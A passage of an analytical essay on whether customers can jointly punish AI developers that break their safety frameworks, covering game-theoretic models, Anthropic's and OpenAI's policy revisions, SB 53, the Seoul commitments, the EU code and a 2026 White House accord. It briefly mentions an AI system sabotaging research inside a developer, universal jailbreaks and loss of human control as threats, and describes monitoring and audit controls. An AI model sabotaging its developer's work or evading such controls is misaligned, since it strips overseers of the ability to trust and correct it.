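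Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need each other because boycotting is a sacrifice that achieves nothing unless both make it. Some of the people who deal with Ostler have reasons to act alone. If the bank no longer trusts Ostler's models, it protects itself by switching to another developer, whether or not anyone follows. A researcher may resign because she can't do the work in good conscience, and an investor who pays less for shares in a risky company is protecting her own money. Their reasons don't have to match, since in the example ten customers who leave for ten different reasons still cost the seller 40.

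The customers have to react to the same conduct, though. If five care only about testing and the other five only about security, a seller that skimps on testing loses 20 but still comes out 10 ahead.

Different standards can also make a seller more careful. A customer worth 8 a period would cost the seller 32 by leaving, which is enough to deter it on its own. The seller then has to meet that customer's standard, even if the others would accept less. With several customers of that size, it would have to meet the strictest standard among them on each point. It can't do that if their demands conflict, for example if one insists that Ostler publish its test results in full and another that it keep the dangerous parts secret.

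A common definition would not by itself get the customers to act. If a boycott needs eight of ten customers, each may hope that eight others will join so that it doesn't have to. Hadfield and Weingast avoid this problem by having only two buyers and requiring both. With more buyers, they expect the problem to be milder in their model than in most, because a buyer who sits out a boycott makes the others doubt that the rule still has support, but they leave that case to future work.

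People can recognize flagrant cheating without a detailed code, as Yahya's dispute with Ya'qub suggested. Hadfield and Weingast accept that even very different buyers would probably condemn a seller who delivered nothing. Ostler's customers would presumably agree that it had broken its pledge if it promised adequate tests and ran none.

But a seller can choose how to cheat. Suppose it gains 35 by skipping its tests, which each customer has a 0.95 probability of calling a breach, and 30 by cutting them short, which each has a 0.6 probability of calling one. If a boycott needs eight customers, the seller ends up 2.7 worse off by skipping the tests and 24.4 better off by shortening them, so it shortens them. A developer that understood its customers would do the same. It might therefore never commit a flagrant breach, and we could learn little from that record about whether its reputation kept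 it honest in the doubtful cases.

### How close agreement has to be

Customers will never agree about everything, so it matters how much they can disagree and still punish together. Economists have studied a closely related question about evidence. In many models of cooperation, everyone sees the same public signal of how the others have behaved, and they all start punishing when the signal is bad. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) examines what happens when each player instead has a private signal that nearly always matches the others'.

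Almost-public monitoring roughly requires that a player who sees a bad signal be at least 1 − ε sure that everyone else saw one too, where ε is small. This comes close to common knowledge, which means everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A punishment that works with public signals can fail completely when the signals are only nearly public. In Mailath and Morris's example, two players choose in each period whether to work or shirk. They get 2 each if both work and nothing if both shirk. If only one works, the worker loses 1 and the shirker gets 3. Neither sees the other's choice, only a good or bad signal that depends on what both did. Under a strategy called grim trigger, they work until the first bad signal and then shirk forever. If they see the same signals and care enough about the future, neither gains by departing from this strategy.

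With private signals, the first player might see a bad signal and start shirking, nearly sure that her partner saw it too. She then sees one good signal after another. If good signals are more likely when one player works than when neither does, each one makes her more confident that her partner missed the bad signal and is still working. Eventually she is confident enough to prefer working again. Grim trigger requires her to shirk forever, so it is no longer an equilibrium.

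Mailath and Morris prove that a broad class of strategies in which an early signal can affect behaviour forever fails in this way. Making ε smaller doesn't prevent this if at least one player's private signals are varied enough to shift her beliefs about the others. But if behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals, any equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers to follow the plan survives once the signals match closely enough. How closely they must match depends on the game, so there is no general percentage that customers would have to reach.

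Short memories help because old disagreements stop mattering. Suppose the bank and the hospital chain agree about 99 releases in 100, with each disagreement independent of the last. They have a 97 per cent chance of agreeing about all of Ostler's last three releases, but only a 37 per cent chance of agreeing about all of its last hundred. If both avoided Ostler only when it had broken its word in any of the last three releases, they would usually make the same decision. If both refused ever again to rent from a developer that had broken its word, they could disagree for years because of one case. Harbord's argument against permanent shunning therefore applies to disputed verdicts as well as uncertain facts.

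In *Folk theorems with bounded recall under (almost) perfect monitoring*, Mailath and Olszewski (2011) found that forgetting old offences need not weaken deterrence when players can observe each other almost perfectly. They proved a version of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. Their version holds even when players consider only recent events and see slightly different signals. But Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota in which limited memory drastically reduces what players can achieve in some versions of the prisoners' dilemma, the kind of game in the example above. Customers who can barely see inside a developer may be closer to that case.

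Mailath and Morris test particular strategies, so they don't show that cooperation is impossible whenever signals differ. Other economists have built models that sustain cooperation by having players randomise between actions that are equally good for them. The hospital's purchasing department probably wouldn't choose its AI supplier that way.

These results apply to Ostler if we treat each customer's verdict as her signal. They also suggest a weakness in Hadfield and Weingast's arrangement, in which one missed boycott ends all boycotts forever. Mailath and Morris's theorem doesn't cover it directly, because its buyers see every delivery and classify it without error. But if buyers sometimes read the rule differently, an arrangement with such a long memory could collapse over a single misunderstanding.

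### What customers would have to know about each other

Suppose the hospital's buyer comes to agree with the bank that Ostler's two weeks of testing were inadequate, and the other eight customers privately think so too. Each customer sees that nobody has left and assumes the rest are satisfied. If a boycott needs eight customers, all ten may keep renting the model because they lack common knowledge that they agree.

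Ostler could add fifty pages on test methods to its framework without giving customers that knowledge, and they might find more to disagree about in the longer text. A short bright-line clause would work better, such as a promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory has published its test results. Everybody can see whether the results are out and knows that the others can see it too, though the clause doesn't specify how good the tests must be.

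Ostler's customers can also talk to each other, unlike the players in Mailath and Morris's model. If eight customers announced before the release that they would count anything under two months of testing as inadequate, they would have a common standard even if Ostler didn't change its framework. If they announced this only after the release, Ostler could reply that it had never promised two months.

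## The view that each developer's own framework is standard enough

The own-framework standard judges each developer only by the promises in its own safety framework. Ostler's reply that it never promised two months of testing is a good one under this standard. Customers can apply the standard without agreeing on how much testing a dangerous model needs, as long as they agree on what Ostler promised and whether Ostler did it.

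### One text, one reading

People often judge a promise by its own terms. If one builder promises a house by June and another by September, their customers can agree on who was late without deciding how long a house should take to build.

The standard also fits Hadfield and Weingast's model better than it might seem to. "Developers must do what they have published" is a general and public rule, even though it requires different things of different developers. Each developer wrote its own framework, so it can hardly complain that it had no say in the rule. The bank's risk officer has to read only the frameworks of developers whose models she might rent.

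In October 2024, Anthropic published a review listing several ways it had fallen short of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but they still breached the policy. Readers could tell that Anthropic was late without knowing how often other companies test their models.

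Readers can also help settle what a framework means. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), one threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked for clearer wording, since this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the amount researchers get done. Five weeks later, Anthropic explained that it meant the first. The difference matters because doubling what researchers get done need not double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year that brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a measure combining computing power and better algorithms. Doubled progress would then mean an 81-fold increase in one year.

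A correction like this requires an author willing to explain itself and readers who accept the explanation. In 2026 outsiders disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

### Why it might help for frameworks to differ

When the first frameworks appeared, nobody knew how best to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold safety margin in scale between the models it tested and models that might cross a threshold. A year later the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques. It replaced the figure with a more general requirement. If a dozen developers had signed a common text with the same figure, they would all have promised something that at least one of them couldn't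 measure, and correcting the mistake would have required a new agreement among all twelve.

Separate frameworks let developers try different methods in the meantime. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks to assess their models, while most other developers do not. Good ideas may also spread without an agreement. Explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the first version would start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and the other two companies might have written frameworks anyway.

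But methods can compete only if someone can tell which works better. If one developer publishes a benchmark score and another publishes a written argument that its model is safe, a customer can't easily compare the two. The industry will learn little from having many methods unless researchers can put the results on a common scale.

The other argument for separate frameworks is that developers bargaining over a shared text can agree only to what the least willing of them will accept. Suppose three developers are willing to promise one, three and six months of testing. A text that all three must sign can't require more than one month. If each writes its own framework, two of them will promise more.

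A joint text doesn't have to lower anyone's promises, because the two stricter developers could sign it and keep their longer testing periods. But customers may come to treat one month of testing as adequate and stop caring about anything longer. The stricter developers would then be paying for extra months of testing that won them no business, and they might drop those months.

### Making a developer's own words binding in law

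California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes each developer's own framework the legal standard. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The text that METR quotes requires a developer to describe, among other things, how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Because each developer chooses its own thresholds, two developers could publish very different ones, and each would break this part of the law only by departing from its own.

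According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. If the law applied to Ostler and a court treated its early release as a single violation, the largest possible fine would equal one-thirtieth of the $30 million that Ostler gained by shipping early.

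An official finding could still cost Ostler much more than the fine if it persuaded customers to leave. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, another law firm's guide, warns companies about lost goodwill as well as penalties. Its examples of possible violations are failing to publish or update the framework, make required disclosures, or report a critical safety incident. All of these are easier to prove than inadequate testing. The law will probably be most useful to customers where a framework contains bright-line clauses, which already left them the least to argue about.

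A developer can also have more than one framework, with different definitions in each. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says that separate documents, such as its Frontier Compliance Framework, will cover legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the compliance documents address the definitions in statutes such as SB 53. The same conduct could therefore breach one document and satisfy the other. A customer who hears that Anthropic has broken its framework would need to know which one. A developer that wanted to avoid fines could also keep its boldest promises out of the document it is legally required to follow.

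Federal consumer law might cover those promises too. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial practices, roughly statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In a similar case against Ostler, the FTC would argue that Ostler told customers it tests its models adequately before release, that the bank rented a model partly for that reason, and that Ostler had in fact run no tests.

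This theory is attractive because the Commission would not need to decide how AI developers ought to test their models. It would ask how a reasonable customer understood Ostler's promise, which is the kind of common reading that the own-framework standard needs. The theory is much weaker if Ostler ran two weeks of tests, because reasonable customers already disagree about whether those were adequate. It is also weaker for customers who signed up after Ostler openly changed its policy, since nobody misled them about the new one. Ostler could also argue that hardly any customers had read its framework, so the framework could not have affected what they bought.

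### Two developers that did the same thing

Suppose Ostler has a rival called Pellew. Each has its own biologists test a new model for two weeks, and each earns an extra $30 million by releasing the model two months early. Ostler had promised in its framework that an outside laboratory would repeat the tests before any release, while Pellew had promised only to run its own tests. If each developer is judged by its own framework, Ostler is in breach and Pellew isn't.

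If seven of Ostler's ten customers leave, it loses $35 million and ends up $5 million worse off than if it had kept its pledge. If all seven move to Pellew, they rent a model no better tested than the one they gave up, and Pellew gains $35 million in business on top of the $30 million from its early release.

Defenders of the standard can say that Ostler deserved this. The bank may have chosen Ostler because of the outside laboratory, and a company that breaks a clear promise about testing may break its promises about security too. These are good reasons to trust Ostler less, but doing so doesn't make anyone safer from Pellew's model, and it teaches other developers to promise less.

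If promising an outside laboratory would win a developer $6 million in extra business, but carried a one-in-five chance that it would be unable to keep the promise and would lose $35 million, the expected loss would be $7 million. Because that exceeds the gain, a cautious developer wouldn't make the promise, even if it fully intended to keep it. Anthropic's trouble with the sixfold margin suggests that this risk is real for a company promising things nobody has done before. A developer can avoid the risk by leaving a subject out of its framework. METR found commitments on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve published frameworks, but none in those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, so those three could not have broken such a commitment by being three days late.

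SB 53 adds to this incentive, since a developer that promises more in its framework has more ways to violate it. The law limits the problem a little by requiring every large frontier developer to cover certain subjects, but a developer can cover a subject without promising much.

Customers could avoid developers that promise too little. The bank might decide on its own not to rent from Pellew because Pellew's framework doesn't mention outside tests. But if Pellew will change only when seven customers leave, those seven have to agree on what it should have promised. They can't find that in Pellew's framework, so they need a standard from somewhere else.

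### Rewriting the promise

Judging a developer by its own framework also lets the developer change the standard it is judged by. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks, so a developer that revises its framework by the stated procedure is keeping its word. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so customers may get no advance notice. It keeps old versions online, so anyone can check what it promised on a given date.

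The best-known revision concerns pausing. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Even this pledge was less direct than its reputation suggests. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

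Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest protections moved into the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

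Anthropic also explained that it had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the protections later levels might need were more than any single company could provide. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

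These are serious reasons, but a pledge to pause is supposed to withstand competitive pressure. A company hardly needs to promise that it will pause when pausing would do it little harm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new approach as no longer tying the company to the mast, an allusion to Ulysses, who had himself tied there because he expected to want to get loose.

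Anthropic also considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Revising the policy openly was more honest, but judged only by its own framework, Anthropic would have broken no promise either by removing the pledge or by quietly making it meaningless.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay if necessary to match them. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, kept the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

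In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it. Customers who had left in February because Anthropic removed its pledge might have misjudged how it would behave. But a developer that delays voluntarily can also decide not to delay. Amodei thinks that voluntary commitments aren't sufficient and wants enforceable standards for the whole industry, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

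A much smaller revision shows how hard it can be to judge a change from outside. Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, includes security measures against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the trained model work. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 protections for the first time that month.

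Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For the threat from automated AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stolen weights. This reasoning about the threat is sensible, but because the change came just as the standard began to apply, a customer can't tell whether Anthropic would have changed the old wording if it had been easy to meet.

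OpenAI has instead written the exception into its promise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause from the April 2025 version of the framework that applies when another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the overall risk once a rival has released such a system without comparable ones, so it may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says the last two conditions are meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

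A customer knows about this exception in advance, which is an advantage over a rewrite. But she can't tell from OpenAI's framework alone whether the company has used it properly. She has to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are still better than the rival's, which requires a way to measure both. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections requires a similar comparison. Customers therefore need a common measure to judge these promises, even if they hold each company only to its own words.

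Customers could punish any revision that weakens a promise. That rule would be simple, but under it they would have punished Anthropic for abandoning a margin it couldn't measure. If they instead excused revisions made for good reasons, they would have to agree on which reasons were good.

### Promises with wide exceptions

Even a stable framework may contain few requirements that a developer could break. Coggins and colleagues studied how much the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework obliges the company to do. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action, and reserved "demand" for requirements that nobody can work around. Across 24 categories of AI risk, they found that the framework requests some evaluation in three and some research in three more, and leaves the other 18 to OpenAI's discretion. They found no demand for any evaluation.

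Most of Coggins and colleagues' evidence concerns who makes the decisions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for resourcing the work. The group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads that committee, but they rely on the 2024 announcement of its creation, and he left it later that year. The board is therefore a somewhat better check than they suggest, although nothing obliges it to intervene in a particular case.

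Some of the paper's conclusions are too strong. It argues that OpenAI's framework can't demand anything, partly because it is only a PDF file. By that test even the strictest written pledge would demand nothing, so the finding would tell us little about OpenAI. The paper also says that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, but the evidence shows only that the framework allows such releases. OpenAI had dropped the "medium" label because it made no practical difference to its work, and it had already released o1, a model it rated medium for biological and chemical risks.

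Reputation can work without a document that physically stops anyone, but customers need to be able to tell when a developer has broken its word. The override makes that difficult. Suppose Ostler copied the override, and its chief executive released a model after rejecting his advisers' recommendation of two more months of testing. The bank's risk officer could still argue that Ostler broke its promise of adequate testing, but Ostler could answer that its framework lets the chief executive decide. Even under SB 53, a chief executive who uses a power that the framework gives him is arguably complying with the framework.

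Customers might not bother to defend a text like this, since buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's account boycott only to enforce a rule that forbids enough of what they consider wrong. Ostler's two customers might agree completely on what its framework says and what happened in the release, and still find that almost nothing the risk officer objects to counts as a breach. She would then have little reason to enforce the framework by giving up a good model.

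## The view that joint commitments supply a common yardstick

If Ostler and Pellew had both signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the bank's risk officer could hold them to the same text, which neither could rewrite alone. This would meet the main objection to judging each developer by its own framework, which is that a developer can avoid blame by promising little. But it works only if the Seoul text specifies enough about what a developer must do.

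### What the companies promised in Seoul

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and made eight numbered promises about what it would contain and how they would act on it. The table separates the parts of the text, as AGORA reproduces it, that outsiders can check from those they have to judge. Most of the promises contain both, because anyone can see whether a company has written about a subject, but deciding whether what it wrote is good takes judgment.

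| Promise | Bright-line part | Judgment part |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: publish a framework by the French summit, and explain later changes of approach | The framework and the reasons are public | Whether the framework focuses on severe risks |
| I: assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | None, unless the company publishes its assessments | Whether the assessment was good enough, and when training calls for one |
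| II: set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models have crossed them | The framework contains thresholds, reasons for them and examples | Whether the thresholds are in the right place |
| III: explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The explanation exists | Whether the safeguards would work |
| IV: set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and stop if safeguards can't keep the risk below it | The process exists | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
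| V: keep investing in the ability to do all this | None | How much investment is enough |
| VI: keep promises I to V, and assign roles and "sufficient resources" | The company has named who is responsible | Whether the resources are sufficient |
| VII: tell the public how the company is carrying out the promises | The company has published something | Whether it had good reason to keep the rest secret |
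| VIII: explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks | The explanation exists | Very little |

The eighth promise is the easiest to check and probably the least demanding. A company that gives outsiders no access to its models can keep the promise by disclosing that they have none.

The seventh commitment matters more to customers, because they can't judge a release without knowing what the developer found. But a signatory may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this exception applies, because only the company knows what it is withholding. The text also sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, which left room for a dispute about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

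The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices. Some are fairly easy to check, such as rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Others, such as helping to address the world's greatest challenges, are so broad that a signatory could hardly breach them.

### Who decides what is intolerable

The second and fourth promises matter most because together they define when a developer must stop. Each signatory sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

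The sentence about thresholds leaves open who deems a risk intolerable. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, adopts the natural reading that each company's framework sets out the risks the company itself deems intolerable. A company can define its thresholds by what a model can do, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place, where people will use it or any other relevant factor.

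This freedom has some limits. A company should define its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and align them with international agreements that government has joined. The company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the text doesn't require that outsiders be able to do so.

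These conditions would probably embarrass a developer that wanted an absurd threshold, since it would have to defend the threshold in public. They do much less to make reasonable developers choose similar thresholds. Each company would consult its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so American and Chinese signatories would consult different governments. Even two American companies could consult the same officials and set different thresholds, because the companies make the final decision after hearing the officials' input.

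Governments planned to fill this gap. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Freshfields adds that the European Union joined them, China did not, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit in February 2025. If they had succeeded, the risk officer could have compared Ostler's threshold with an agreed one. A month after the French summit, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

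The companies seem to have liked the flexibility. On the day of the announcement, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was particularly glad to endorse the text's "emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science", as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The need to keep refining approaches was a respectable reason not to fix numbers in 2024, given what happened to Anthropic's sixfold margin. But it also meant that the signatories agreed to have limits without settling what any of them would be.

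### Who published a framework and who did not

The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is the best test so far of whether a joint bright-line clause works. Twenty companies eventually signed. By March 2025, eleven had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. METR listed seven that had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). The other two, IBM and Samsung, were doubtful cases.

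By December NVIDIA had published a framework and xAI had replaced its draft. The other six companies, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu), were still on METR's list ten months after the deadline.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and eight more companies published theirs in the ten months after it. The commitments probably deserve some of the credit, since they set a deadline that would be embarrassing to miss. Some of the eight might have published anyway, because their largest competitors already had frameworks and customers were starting to ask about them. But the deadline had little effect on the seven companies that missed it, only one of which left the list in the following nine months.

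It is also hard to find anyone who punished the other six. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined heads of government in November 2026 at a meeting on AI safety that President Macron convened. Mistral may have published a framework by then. But governments were well placed to make publication a condition of attending such meetings, and if they did so for anyone, they did not announce it.

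The models of joint punishment would predict a weak response here because customers probably did not care about the missed deadline. Disagreement was not the cause, since everybody could see who had missed it and knew that the others could see it too. A bank that rents from Mistral may never have wanted to read its safety framework, and it would protect itself very little by leaving over a document.

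### What the Seoul text adds

Defenders of the Seoul text can still say that it sets the subjects every signatory's framework must cover, which separate frameworks can't do. A signatory therefore can't escape blame by leaving thresholds out of its framework. If Pellew signed the text and published a framework without thresholds, it would be in breach, and a customer could establish this by reading the framework.

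It also gives every signatory a duty to stop, so the risk officer can argue about the facts without first having to show that Ostler promised to withhold a dangerous model. A signatory that announced it would release its next model whatever the tests found would be openly breaking the fourth promise, and the bank and the hospital could agree on this even if they disagreed about biology.

A common text also makes omissions easier to spot. Nobody would have noticed that the Technology Innovation Institute had no safety framework if it had never promised one, because most companies don't have one. Once it had promised, METR could list it as a signatory without a framework. Readers who know that a signatory must explain how it chose its thresholds can also check whether its framework includes the explanation, and graders have since scored the signatories in roughly this way.

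The promise to explain changes also helps. A company can change its framework for good or bad reasons, and customers will mostly miss a change if they can find it only by comparing versions. Under the Seoul text, a company that weakens its approach without publishing its reasons is in breach, even if its own framework lets it make changes quietly.

Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that the text could miss most of what worries the risk officer and still be worth enforcing. A company that signed, published thresholds, reported that its AI model had crossed one, and released the model without any safeguards would presumably lose a lot of goodwill.

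### Two signatories that do the opposite

But a company that sets its own thresholds can usually avoid that position. Suppose Ostler and Pellew have both signed the text and have equally capable models. Each asks 100 people without scientific training to use its model to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. In each test, 20 people succeed, compared with only 5 in a similar group without the model.

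Under Ostler's framework, the risk is intolerable if a model at least triples a beginner's chance of success. Ostler's model quadrupled that chance, and Ostler has no safeguard it trusts, so it withholds the model. Under Pellew's framework, the risk is intolerable if at least half of beginners succeed with the model's help. Only a fifth did, so Pellew releases its model.

Both companies have kept every promise in the Seoul text. Each set a threshold, explained it, gave examples, consulted its government and checked whether its model had crossed the threshold. The hospital's buyer could think Pellew's threshold sensible, because a model that helps a fifth of beginners with one step is a long way from helping them make a weapon, while the risk officer could think it reckless, because a fifth of a large user base is still many people. They disagree about how much risk is too much, and the text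 leaves that decision to Pellew.

If Ostler released its model instead, it would be in breach and Pellew still wouldn't be. The stricter company is easier to condemn, as it was when each developer promised different tests. The joint text gives both companies a threshold, which is better than Pellew having none, but it doesn't give their customers a single threshold to apply to both.

Even the duty to stop is less firm than it looks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Seoul promise to stop has no exception for competitors' actions, so a critic could argue that Anthropic had gone back on the joint text, regardless of its revised policy.

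Anthropic could answer that the signatories agreed their approaches might change as long as they published their reasons, and it published its reasons at length. The critic could reply that the text allows for change because of "the evolving state of the science", whereas Anthropic's main reason was competition. She could add that being allowed to change how it keeps a promise doesn't free a company to drop it. Anthropic might say that it never dropped the promise, because a company may define its thresholds by any relevant risk factor. If a threshold measures only the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, a careful company can release a dangerous model after its competitors do and stay below the threshold.

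Each of these arguments is plausible, and the text doesn't settle which is right. OpenAI's clause on lowering its safeguards after a rival's release raises the same question of whether a competitor's behaviour can make a risk tolerable. The promise to stop can mean the same thing for every signatory only if customers agree on the answer.

### A European code with a regulator behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies more of what a framework must contain than the Seoul text does. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

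By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Every company that signs the safety chapter must consider the same four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it normally has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a margin for error, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

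So the company still decides what is acceptable. Ostler could set its tiers at a tripled chance of success and Pellew at a one-in-two chance, provided that both could measure them. But they would also have to justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act's rules for these models. Because the office would see every company's tiers, it could notice that Pellew's were much looser than the others' and ask why. Over time, its responses to companies might amount to a common limit, even though the code doesn't contain one.

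The code sets some clear rules. For example, a company must report some serious disruptions of critical infrastructure involving its model within two days of learning of them, and some kinds of serious harm to health within fifteen. But these reports go to the AI Office. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on each model, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code may therefore do more to help a regulator punish a developer than to help a bank and a hospital punish it together, unless the regulator tells them what it has found.

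### Auditors and deadlines in the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 has almost the opposite balance, with public dates but very little about what companies must achieve by them. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. An analysis in the National Law Review describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

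The accord lists the dangers the controls should cover, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways, but it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test a model, whether anyone will publish the results, or what the board must do if they are bad. Trump called the document morally binding, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

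A customer would therefore learn very little from checking whether Ostler had an auditor. If the auditor spent an afternoon reviewing the biologists' two weeks of tests, Ostler would meet the accord's provision for an outside check. The risk officer would say that the auditor should have tried to remove the model's refusals, but the accord would support her no more than Ostler's own framework does.

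The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set some deadlines for this work, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, its board committee should have met to review compliance, and the signatories are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls".

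These dates provide a useful, clear test of compliance, and they come much sooner than anything in the other recent texts. On 1 January, a customer can ask the six companies whom they have hired, and any company that can't answer will have missed the deadline. LaCasse presents the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

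The promise of minimum standards could matter most. If the six companies write one set of minimum standards, their customers can refer to it when judging any of them. But the phrase could also mean that each company will have its own standards by the end of January, in which case customers would again have to compare six private documents. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, fits both readings.

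### A common format in the Paris call

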